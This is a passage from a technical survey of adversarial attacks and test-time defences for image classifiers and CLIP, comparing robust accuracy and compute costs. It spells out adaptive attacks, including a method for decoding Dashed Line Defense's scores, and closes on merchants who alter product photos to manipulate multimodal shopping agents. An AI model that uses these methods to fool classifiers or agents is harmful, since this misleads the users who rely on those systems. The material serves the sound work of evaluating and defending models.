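Attackers have limited budgets, and a sixfold increase in attack time would matter to some of them. A spammer who needs 10,000 different pictures would take a little over one year on a single V100 to defeat DiffPure with the PGD attack, and about seven years to defeat the two-path version. Someone who needs one doctored picture would wait about six hours instead of one, which is unlikely to deter them.

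Heavy compute requirements can discourage researchers. *Keep It Real* did no further experiments with its 2,000-GPU-hour attack on a diffusion purifier because of the compute required. But its less demanding attack, which took 1.5 GPU-hours per image, left only 14.1% worst-case accuracy on 64 images. That is a modest amount of compute for an attacker with something to gain.

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The increases in attack time that Yeh and colleagues report, between three and twelve times, are mostly smaller than this tenfold difference. Athalye and colleagues likewise reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps.

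Any measured attack time also depends on the attacker's code. Kassis and colleagues report that processing the random draws in parallel and stopping as soon as an attack succeeds made attacks on diffusion purifiers up to 41 times faster, which more than cancels the slowdown from a second path. The time needed to compute their exact gradients also grows only linearly with the number of denoising steps T, without the adjoint method's extra log₂T factor. Newer hardware shortens attacks further. It also speeds up the defence, so the ratio of attack time to defence time stays about the same, but times reported in V100-seconds become outdated.

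Attackers can also avoid running the whole defence. For their PGD test on DiffPure, Yeh and colleagues computed gradients through as many steps as the purifier takes, although Lee and Kim's shortened process had given almost the same robust accuracy. An attacker might similarly craft images against DiffPure, or against a version of the two-path defence that needs less computation, and then use them on the full two-path defence. Yeh and colleagues report no such test.

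A shortcut does not always work against the full defence. Defense-GAN, an early defence for pictures of handwritten digits, uses many steps of gradient descent to find the closest picture that a generator network can produce. Its designers attacked the strongest version through all those steps and fooled it less than 5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues instead searched the generator's outputs for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and found one every time, each in under a minute. These pictures failed against the full defence because it did not reproduce them exactly. Athalye and colleagues needed BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 55%.

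A long attack time also makes the robust accuracy harder to check. At 22,722 seconds per image, attacking 64 images takes 17 days on one V100, and attacking 1,000 would take almost nine months. Yeh and colleagues count this slowness in the defence's favour, but it probably also explains why their PGD comparison rests on four images.

*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a more informative estimate of the computation an attack needs. It multiplies the computation for one backward pass by the numbers of steps, restarts and random draws. A backward pass through the new defence took 5.4 times as much computation as one through an adversarially trained network. The experiments used 800 passes against the defence and 5,000 against the trained networks so that the total computation was similar. Each setting was then raised in turn to check that more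 computation would not lower accuracy much further.

Yeh and colleagues could use the same method to turn their attack times into a testable claim. They would need to report the two-path version's robust accuracy after 3,633 seconds of attack per image, the time PGD took against DiffPure, and how far that accuracy falls as the attack continues.

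## Test-time defences of CLIP

Diffusion purifiers need a second network and often run it many times per image. Since 2025, several teams have built test-time defences for CLIP, a public model that can classify pictures using labels chosen after training. These defences use only CLIP itself, and most add a fraction of a second per image.

CLIP consists of an image encoder f, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder g, which does the same for a sentence. Training on 400 million captioned pictures made the embedding of a picture similar to that of its caption. To classify a picture x, the user writes a sentence t_c for each possible label c, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP returns the label for which the cosine similarity between f(x) and g(t_c) is highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because new labels require no training images.

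CLIP has almost no robustness without a defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested it on 16 datasets, where its clean accuracy averaged 61.5%. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255 reduced that to 2.7%, and a budget of 4/255 reduced it to 0.1%.

Adversarial training makes CLIP more robust, but it damages the general ability that makes CLIP useful. Xing and colleagues used three published methods to fine-tune the image encoder on attacked pictures from the small photo dataset Tiny ImageNet. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose to between 20.0% and 28.8%, while average clean accuracy fell to between 40.3% and 51.0%. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet itself rose with all three methods, so the encoder had specialised in that dataset. Fine-tuning on more varied pictures might do less damage.

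### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues propose test-time counterattacks (TTC), a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It relies on what they call false stability, where a little random noise moves the embedding of a PGD-attacked image less than that of a clean one. In their explanation, PGD finds a point where the encoder reacts strongly to changes in one particular direction. Random noise spreads over all directions, so very little of it points that way.

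TTC processes a picture x as follows:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and measure the relative shift τ = ‖f(x+n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from the noisy copy and take N gradient steps that increase ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖, keeping the added change δ within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the N later versions of δ, giving version i a weight proportional to e²ⁱ. Add the result to the picture and classify it.

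With N = 2, the last version of δ gets 87% of the weight. The steps move the image away from where the attacker put it, but don't direct it towards the right label, which the defender doesn't know.

Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255.

| | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
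| CLIP, attack at 1/255 | 61.51% | 2.70% | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| TTC with two steps, attack at 1/255 | 59.75% | 39.17% | 49.39% | 38.41% |
| CLIP, attack at 4/255 | 61.51% | 0.09% | 59.69% | 0.00% |
| TTC with five steps, attack at 4/255 | 55.99% | 20.63% | 34.00% | 12.68% |

At 1/255, TTC does much better than versions of hedge defence and the anti-adversary layer adapted to CLIP, which averaged 13.8% and 12.0%.

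With two steps, clean accuracy drops by only 1.8 points on average, but by ten points on ImageNet. With five steps, clean accuracy falls by almost 26 points on ImageNet, and from 87.4% to 64.7% on a collection of pet photographs. In its own tests, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also found that TTC lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 68.1% to 54.7%.

TTC raises clean accuracy on satellite photographs from 42.6% to 53.2%, which makes its average loss of clean accuracy smaller, but random noise without any counterattack gives exactly the same result. Without that dataset, the average loss with two steps is about 2.6 points. One of TTC's largest gains in robust accuracy, from 0.1% to 52.9%, is on microscope images with only two possible labels, where guessing would do about as well.

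A real defender also can't match the number of steps to the attack, because the attacker's budget is unknown. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps in that case, which gives less protection against attacks at 4/255.

All these robust accuracies were measured under zero-knowledge attacks, where the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know that TTC is running. The appendix to the same paper ends with an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack by a single gradient step and runs PGD through it. The appendix gives the formula for this attack but no robust accuracy under it.

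### TTC's average inference time

TTC uses more computation on suspicious images than on others, so its average inference time depends on what fraction of the images are suspicious. We can estimate this time from the algorithm by counting forward passes through the image encoder.

Every picture needs two passes, one for f(x) and one for f(x+n). If the picture passes the noise test, the second embedding also gives the label. A suspicious picture needs N gradient steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and then a final forward pass. The first gradient step can reuse f(x+n), so the total is N + 2 forward and N backward passes. If p is the share of suspicious pictures and a backward pass takes b times as long as a forward one, then

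average time = 2 + p · N · (1 + b) forward passes.

An image that passes the test takes as long as 2 forward passes. With b between 1 and 2, a suspicious image takes as long as 6 to 8 forward passes with two steps and 12 to 17 with five.

The share p mixes two rates. If attackers altered a share a of the pictures, and the test flags a share d of attacked pictures and a share e of clean ones, then

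p = a · d + (1 − a) · e.

CLIP's published accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures is 59.3% with random noise alone and 34.0% with five-step TTC. Only counterattacked pictures can account for the difference, so TTC must have flagged at least a quarter of the clean pictures. It therefore averages at least 4.5 forward passes per picture on ImageNet, even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is the same in both cases, which suggests that TTC flagged hardly any clean pictures.

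The saving also depends on how the code handles batches. It has to remove the unsuspicious images from a batch before the gradient steps. If it instead runs the whole batch through every step whenever one image looks suspicious, then with 128 images per batch and 5% false alarms, only about one clean batch in 700 would avoid the extra work.

### R-TPT and MAC

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes the text side of CLIP instead of the picture. It makes 64 randomly altered views of the picture and selects those on which CLIP is most certain. It then takes one gradient step on the embeddings of the words "a photo of a" and combines the predictions from all the views.

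An earlier method without a defensive purpose chose the gradient step to make the average prediction p̄ more certain. Certainty here means low entropy H, and the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ p̄),

where p_b is the prediction for view b and KL measures how far it lies from the average. Minimising the second part pulls all views towards agreement, which is harmful if the attacked original has distorted the average. R-TPT therefore minimises only the first part. In the final vote, views that resemble their nearest neighbours count for more, and the attacked original usually gets a weight near zero.

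Most of R-TPT's measured robustness comes from averaging over the views. On eight datasets at 1/255, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a plain average raised robust accuracy from 2.4% to 41.3%. Weighting the views raised it to 44.3%, and adding the gradient step raised it to 45.8%. The gradient step also added about two points of clean accuracy, but it forces R-TPT to process pictures one at a time.

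These averages contain a small error. On pictures of aircraft, each method's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, even for undefended CLIP, so the attack evidently did not run on them. In the corresponding results for a larger CLIP model, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) lists 17.2% for R-TPT on aircraft instead of 31.7%, which lowers R-TPT's eight-dataset average from 51.4% to 49.6%.

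Kim and Um propose a successor to TTC called MAC. It makes one altered copy of the picture and runs a four-step counterattack on both the original and the copy, with a budget of 8/255. It then measures how far a further random alteration moves each embedding. If d is that distance, MAC multiplies the counterattack by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7)/0.01))

and averages the scores for the two pictures. MAC expects attacked pictures to move more than clean ones, the reverse of TTC's assumption, because its alterations include small rotations and shifts as well as noise. Without these geometric changes, its robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

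Kim and Um describe the weighting as soft, but w rises from under 1% to over 99% as d goes from 0.65 to 0.75, so it works almost like a switch. The weighting saves no time, because MAC computes the counterattack for every picture before setting how much of it to use. Each prediction takes 14 forward and 8 backward passes, whether the picture is clean or attacked.

Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 on CLIP alone, MAC averaged 45.2% accuracy over ten datasets, R-TPT 37.5% and TTC 6.8%. TTC also averaged 6.8% on the nine of those datasets that Xing and colleagues used, where they had reported 16.7% under ten steps of PGD. The two teams may have used different numbers of counterattack steps, but ten steps of PGD were probably too few.

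### Measured time and memory

In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) compared the inference times of TTC and R-TPT with that of their new defence. The table combines their results with those of Kim and Um, who also measured the extra memory needed for one image.

| | Seconds per image, RTX A6000 (Su and Balogh) | Seconds per image, A100 (Kim and Um) | Memory, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.18 GB |
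| TTC | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.25 GB |
| ATAC | 0.018 | — | — |
| MAC | — | 0.14 | 0.27 GB |
| R-TPT | 0.92 | 6.73 | 1.89 GB |

R-TPT takes 44 times as long as TTC in one comparison and 84 times as long in the other. Sheng and colleagues, who developed R-TPT, measured 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views and 0.20 seconds with 16. Using 16 views reduced robust accuracy by only one point.

The A100 times probably include a lot of work outside the network, such as loading pictures, because TTC takes only a third longer than CLIP despite needing at least two forward passes to CLIP's one. If CLIP's 0.06 seconds are mostly overhead, the time each defence adds is more informative than its total time. TTC adds 0.02 seconds and MAC adds 0.08, a ratio that roughly fits their numbers of passes if TTC counterattacks most pictures. Neither team states how many of the timed pictures were clean, and that number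 affects the time for TTC but not for the other defences.

### Applying a slow defence only to suspicious pictures

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Beyond False Stability* that TTC's noise test can also fail because its noise is too weak. When they increased the noise, the effect reversed, and the embeddings of attacked pictures moved much further than those of clean ones. The reversal appeared with several kinds of noise and with geometric changes, but largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

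They use this stronger test to decide which pictures get an existing defence. Pictures with a small shift go straight to CLIP, and the others get the defence. Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, this selective use raised the mean of clean and robust accuracy over eight datasets from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT. On ImageNet and four variants, where TTC had harmed many clean pictures, its mean rose from 56.1% to 66.2%. TTC's original mean of 65.7% requires a robust accuracy of at least 31%, even if clean accuracy is perfect. This is far above the 6.8% that Kim and Um found for TTC under the same kind of attack, so the two teams must have used different settings or versions of CLIP.

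A gate could save a lot of time with a defence as slow as R-TPT. The next table uses the 252-fold slowdown that Su and Balogh measured for R-TPT, and assumes that the test flags 95% of attacked pictures and 5% of clean ones and that the gate needs two forward passes. All times are multiples of CLIP's own.

| Share of pictures attacked | TTC, two steps | R-TPT behind a gate | R-TPT on every picture |
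|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2–2.3 | 15 | 252 |
| 1% | 2.2–2.4 | 17 | 252 |
| 50% | 4–5 | 128 | 252 |
| 100% | 5.8–7.7 | 241 | 252 |

When attacks are rare, false alarms account for most of the average inference time. If 1% of pictures are attacked, about five in six flagged pictures are clean, and halving the false alarm rate would cut the average time by more than a third. A benchmark with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures would overstate the average time on such traffic more than sevenfold. An operator still has to plan for the time in the last row of the table, because anyone can slow the service down by sending many pictures that trigger the gate, even if they don't fool CLIP.

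Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, also use the suspicion test to decide how strongly to correct a picture. They measure the shift of the embedding under weak noise and under strong noise, and compute

r = (strong shift − weak shift) / weak shift.

The defence averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation 0.03 + 0.042r, and moves the original embedding towards and past that average. It decides whether to intervene partly by measuring how much a slight geometric change to the image alters CLIP's prediction.

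Across 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP keeps about 60% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. A sixteenfold larger budget should make an attack considerably more effective, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests that this evaluation may overstate robustness. The attack was non-adaptive, as it targeted CLIP without the defence.

### Attacks that give away the right label

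ATAC, the defence by Su and Balogh, shows why a stronger attack on CLIP can be easier to undo. It makes five altered copies of a picture x, one mirrored and four rotated, and computes the differences dᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ) between the original embedding and those of the copies. If the picture is clean, these differences tend to point in various directions. If PGD has altered it, they tend to agree, because each copy has lost part of the attacker's change. ATAC measures the agreement as the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and their mean. If that exceeds 0.85, it replaces the embedding f(x) by

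f(x) + 7 · (mean of the dᵢ).

This takes six forward passes and no gradients.

ATAC's robust accuracy averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255, while its clean accuracy was 60.2%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

Su and Balogh noticed this and looked for the cause. Ordinary PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the true label, so the direction of the push contains information about that label. ATAC recovers this information by moving the embedding back. To test this explanation, they changed the attack on CLIP but not the defence. The averages cover six datasets.

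| Attack on CLIP alone | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| The same with a budget of 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops once the label is wrong | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Pushing the embedding away without using the label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 0.2% | 35.4% |

No classifier can do better than guessing against the best possible attack at a budget of 127.5/255, so ATAC's 88.7% accuracy shows that PGD on CLIP alone was far weaker than that attack. The same weakness may explain why ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.

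### Adaptive attacks on TTC, ATAC and MAC

Su and Balogh also attacked the whole of ATAC in two ways, both times replacing the on/off threshold with a steep but smooth curve so that gradients could pass through it. In the "lure" attack, they deliberately triggered the correction and searched for an image that was still misclassified afterwards. In the "avoid" attack, they tried to fool CLIP while keeping the agreement too low to trigger the correction. They built similar attacks on TTC.

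The lure attack was more effective against both defences. The avoid attack left ATAC with 24.3%, probably because raising the loss for the true label tends to produce the agreement that the attack has to suppress. The next table gives averages over six datasets at 4/255, with ten attack steps. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, trained at the same budget. They are static, so a direct PGD attack already covers the whole system.

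| | Clean | Attack on CLIP alone | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.5% | — | 6.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | — | 7.6% |
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 76.7% | 7.2% |

ATAC loses nine tenths of its robust accuracy under adaptive attack, but it still matches the fine-tuned models, and its clean accuracy is over 20 points higher than theirs. This would be useful if it held up, but the adaptive figures seem to come from only 240 pictures per dataset, since they are all multiples of 1/240, and ten steps is a short search for an attack. TTC's 1.3% may be slightly too low for the standard version, because Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 in this test, half the usual value.

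A longer attack would be easy to run. The lure attack on ATAC took 0.65 seconds per picture, compared with 0.15 for TTC. Su and Balogh count the longer time as a further benefit of their defence, but an attacker could still produce about 5,500 pictures an hour. At the same speed per step, an evaluator could attack 1,000 pictures with 1,000 steps each in 18 hours on one processor.

Kim and Um tested MAC with 100 steps of PGD through the whole defence, using BPDA with the identity function to approximate MAC's gradient. MAC's robust accuracy over ten datasets fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. They emphasise that TTC kept only 2.4% under this attack. However, the attack targeted MAC, so it only tested transfer to TTC, and R-TPT kept 36.2% for the same reason. MAC's 17.5% can't be compared with ATAC's 7.2%, because the attack on ATAC used gradients through the actual defence, while the attack on MAC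 used a crude approximation.

### Attackers who don't know the defence

Some designers consider zero-knowledge tests more realistic. Sheng and colleagues argue that attackers rely on open-source models and don't know which algorithm the victim has added. Few organisations can afford to train their own CLIP, so most choose from a few public versions. Someone who crafts a picture against one of these can try it on many services without knowing anything else about them. A defence that takes little compute and stops such pictures would be valuable, even if a determined attacker could beat it.

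Images made to defeat MAC lowered R-TPT's robust accuracy only from 37.5% to 36.2%, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence may gain little.

But an attacker can also succeed without knowing about any defence. ATAC's robust accuracy fell from 81% to 35% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label. Many real attackers would want that, for example to make a banned product look like a permitted one. Hiding other parts of the system doesn't help much either. Sheng and colleagues crafted pictures with six different wordings of the text prompt, and CLIP failed on all of them.

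The argument also assumes that the defence stays obscure. The code for TTC, R-TPT and MAC is public, and if one of these defences became as common as CLIP itself, attackers would routinely include it in their gradients. Attackers may also learn about a defence from the system's behaviour, which matters for web-shopping agents too.

A zero-knowledge test can make even a static model look much more robust than it is. *R-TPT* reports robust accuracies of 32.2% and 13.1% for the TeCoA version of CLIP in two comparisons with the same budget and identical clean accuracies. The higher figure probably comes from images crafted against ordinary CLIP, and the lower one from attacking the TeCoA version directly.

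### CLIP-MAD and the common weakness

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined six recent test-time defences of CLIP and found that their reported robustness was substantially overestimated. All six failed under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence takes a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked pictures, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper argues that assuming this difference is the defences' fundamental weakness.

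The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets the measurement by widening the range of adversarial images so that the assumed difference no longer holds. It doesn't need full gradients through the defence, and combining it with existing attacks can make them stronger. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various defences.

TTC's noise test, the high-noise gate, ATAC's agreement score and MAC's corruption measure were all developed using pictures from attacks that were not designed to imitate clean ones. The later tests use clearer differences between clean and attacked pictures, but an attacker can search for pictures that reduce these differences.

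The consequences are worse for CLIP than for the adversarially trained networks that Croce and colleagues examined in 2022. Those networks kept much of their own robustness when an attack got past the defence. Undefended CLIP has almost no robustness, so an attacker needs only a picture that fools CLIP and looks clean to the test. Putting the defence on a fine-tuned CLIP can restore some of that protection. In the zero-knowledge tests by Xing and colleagues at 1/255, TTC raised the robust accuracy of TeCoA from 26.5% to 29.1%, and that of FARE, a gentler form of fine-tuning, from 20.0% to 33.9%. An attacker who defeats TTC would still have to fool the fine-tuned network, but clean accuracy with TTC is only 39.8% for TeCoA and 49.9% for FARE.

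## Altering output scores to stop query attacks

Many online image classifiers have private weights and return only labels with confidence scores. An attacker can still use the scores to find adversarial images by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture. Some defences therefore alter the scores after the network has classified the image. The fastest add a fraction of a millisecond to inference time per image and leave clean accuracy unchanged because they change no labels. Their robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the attack takes the defence into account.

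### Searching with scores alone

A score-based query attack tries to lower the margin, the lead of the right label y over its closest rival:

L(x) = z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ(x),

where zᵢ is the score of label i. The network answers correctly as long as L is positive. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Make a random change to the current image, within the perturbation budget.
2. Submit the result and compute the margin from the returned scores.
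3. Keep the change if the margin fell, and discard it otherwise.

The search stops when the margin turns negative or the queries run out. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed changing square patches at random positions, and this method later became the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% after 100 queries per image and to 0.09% after 2,500.

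The number of queries is a better measure of how hard these attacks are than attack time, because faster hardware doesn't reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. An operator can also charge for queries, limit them, or look for long runs of nearly identical pictures.

### Reversing the loss curve

Chen and colleagues designed a defence, AAA, that shows the attacker a false margin. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the order within each. In the simpler version, AAA-linear,

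shown margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊…⌋ means rounding down. In the lowest interval, this is just 6 − L.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a score of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", with all other labels lower. The true margin is 5, and AAA-linear shows 1. The attacker then tries some random changes:

- One lowers the true margin to 4. The shown margin rises to 2, so the attacker discards a useful change.
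- Another raises the true margin to 5.5. The shown margin falls to 0.5, so the attacker keeps a harmful one.
- A third would raise the true margin from 5.5 to 6.2, in the next interval. The shown margin would jump to 11.8, so the attacker discards it.

The search settles at a true margin just below 6, further from an error than where it began. The attack could still succeed only if a single change pushed the true margin below zero. The label stays "cat" throughout because the shown margin never turns negative.

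AAA adjusts the scores in 100 small optimisation steps, which also bring the reported confidence closer to the network's actual accuracy. On an RTX 2080 Ti, the steps raised the time per CIFAR-10 image by 14%, from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds. Clean accuracy was 94.84%. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, AAA-linear had a robust accuracy of 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network.

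An attacker who suspects a reversed curve can look for higher shown margins instead. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, AAA-linear's robust accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, which uses a wave-shaped curve. In the lowest interval, it shows L − 4.2 · sin(π(L − 3)/3).

| True margin | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
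| Shown by AAA-linear | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Shown by AAA-sine | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

With AAA-sine, a search for lower values gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and a search for higher values gets stuck elsewhere. With 100 queries, accuracy was 78.34% under the ordinary attack and 76.41% under the reversed one.

### Alternating between lowering and raising

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked AAA-sine by combining the two searches. Their attack lowers the shown margin until 23 candidates in a row bring no progress, then raises it until progress stalls again, and keeps alternating. In the example, lowering takes the true margin from 5 to about 4.3, raising can take it on to about 1.7, and lowering can then take it below zero. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9%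 to 17.5% with AAA-linear.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) call the same tactic Pendulum in *Random Logit Scaling*. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries per image, it raised the attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 81.42%. The average number of queries per successful attack also rose, from 115 to 2,946. Part of this rise in queries probably comes from the attack moving in the wrong direction, since the shown margin rises in both directions from the bottom of a dip.

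Chen and colleagues had stopped their adaptive tests at 100 queries, far too few to reveal this weakness. A longer non-adaptive attack wouldn't have revealed it either. When Dashtbani and colleagues gave the non-adaptive attack 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, its success rate against AAA-sine rose only from 44.0% to 46.2%.

At 1.163 milliseconds per query, attacking 1,000 images with 2,500 queries each takes about 48 minutes, so computing time was not the obstacle here, though it often is with diffusion purifiers. Chen and colleagues argued instead that real attackers would need many queries and much manual effort to work out which defence they faced. The alternating tactic requires little knowledge of the defence, because the attacker only has to notice that progress has stalled.

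### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth curve gives the attacker a direction to follow. Their own method, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two lines. With their settings, the lines in the lowest interval are

upper line: 1.8 + 0.7 · L
lower line: 1.8 − 0.3 · L

and the defence switches from one to the other every 0.12 units of true margin.

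At a true margin of 4.9, for example, DLD uses the upper line and shows 5.23. If a change lowers the true margin to 4.7, DLD uses the lower line and shows 0.39. The attacker keeps this change, which is real progress. But every smaller positive margin shows a value above 0.39, so the search stalls. If the attacker then switches to raising the shown margin, it may accept a true margin of 4.6, where the upper line shows 5.02. From there, seeking higher shown values leads only to larger true margins.

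For a version that picks the upper line at random with probability p, Fu and colleagues prove that the ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the image starts with a true margin of at least τ and that each step changes the margin by less than ε. With p = ½, τ = 6 and ε = 1, the bound is about 3%. In the RegNet-Y experiment, the ordinary attack beat the random version on 23% of images, so many real images probably have smaller margins or allow larger steps.

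The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended network classified correctly, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) and 2,500 queries. The undefended network's clean accuracy on these pictures is therefore 100%, and DLD does not change it. Fu and colleagues call the added computing time negligible but report no measurement. DLD should take less time than AAA, because it applies a short formula instead of 100 optimisation steps.

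All the attacks in the next table are versions of Square Attack, which Fu and colleagues chose because it ranked strongest of its kind in the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023). The third version accepts a random half of worse candidates. The fourth, simulated annealing, accepts most of them at first and fewer as the search goes on.

| RegNet-Y, robust accuracy | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
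|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Alternating | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting half of worse candidates | 32.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

DLD's lowest accuracy under attack, 66.3%, is well above AAA's, but it comes from a simulated annealing attack that left even the undefended network at 61.5%. This attack wastes many of its steps, since after 500 of them it still accepts a candidate that is one point worse about 84% of the time. Under it, DLD's lead over no defence was only three to five points on each of the three networks tested. The 66.3% is also the lowest average for a single attack, and taking the worst result for each image across attacks would give a lower figure.

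### Recovering the true margin

The formulas suggest a much stronger attack, which Fu and colleagues did not test. They argue that an attacker can't tell which line a score comes from. But in the lowest interval, the upper line never goes below 1.8 and the lower line never goes above it. The shown value s therefore identifies the line, and the attacker can solve for the true margin:

L = (s − 1.8)/0.7 if s is above 1.8, and L = (1.8 − s)/0.3 if it is below.

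A shown value of 0.39 gives 4.7, as in the example. For every other interval, the attacker subtracts the interval's lower end and then does the same calculation. An attacker who decodes each answer this way can run the ordinary attack as if there were no defence. This attack left RegNet-Y with 3.1% accuracy after 2,500 queries.

Fu and colleagues rejected the random version of DLD because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared, which they estimated would take about five queries. Decoding the fixed version takes only one query, but it requires knowing the interval length and the slopes of the lines. The standard settings are public. An operator could choose secret settings, but an attacker could probably estimate them from recorded scores, because wrong guesses would make the decoded margin jump between nearly identical pictures.

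Dashtbani and colleagues' defence has a similar weakness. For each query, it draws a random number and multiplies all the scores by it, which preserves the label. When the factors ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 43% of CIFAR-10 images, and on 70% to 76% if the attacker averaged 25 to 100 answers per candidate. Attackers may not need to average, because this scaling doesn't change AutoAttack's DLR loss.

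*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores, which adds about 15% to inference time. On ImageNet with a vision transformer and 1,000 queries, it reports a worst-case success rate of 30.12% over two adaptive attacks, compared with 40.53% for AAA-sine. The adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary, non-adaptive Square Attack, which succeeded against the defence 33.83% of the time. One of the adaptive attacks averages ten answers to the same query, but the defence is deterministic, so all ten answers are identical and averaging them only uses up queries.

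### Distorted confidence, and attackers who don't need scores

These defences can distort the confidence scores that ordinary users see, which neither clean accuracy nor inference time measures. If only two labels are plausible, a true margin of 4.7 corresponds to 99% confidence, but DLD shows a margin of 0.39, which corresponds to 60%. A nearly identical picture with a true margin of 4.9 would get over 99%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that longer intervals distort the scores more, but they do not measure how well the reported confidence matches the network's accuracy. AAA improved this match, lowering the average calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.52% to 2.46%.

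An operator could also return only the label, which stops every attack that relies on scores. Attackers would then need label-only attacks, such as the one that defeated the anti-adversary layer. AAA and DLD don't protect against these because they don't change the labels. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, but a large perturbation budget makes them effective. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, AAA-linear kept 63.46% accuracy under Square Attack. A label-only attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 10.38%, and it should reduce the accuracy of the network with AAA to about the same level.

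Neither team claims protection against an attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker can skip the score-altering step and run PGD on the network alone. As with the anti-adversary layer, the resulting images fool the network with or without DLD, so an ordinary network's white-box robust accuracy stays close to zero. Chen and colleagues say AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, and warn that it would still raise a network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

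## Cleaning the images that web-shopping agents see

Shopping agents choose products for their users from a picture of a web page. A seller who alters a product photo can therefore influence every agent that visits the page, without sending any of them a query. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, tests whether an agent can protect itself by cleaning the page image first. JPEG compression and added noise, which need the least computation, offered little protection once the attacker took them into account. A diffusion purifier protected agents much better but takes seconds per page.

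### An attack through one product photo

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) described this attacker early on as an ordinary site user, such as a seller, who can alter one picture and leaves about 95% of the screen untouched. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a merchant alters a product's photo so that agents buy the product even though it doesn't meet their users' criteria.

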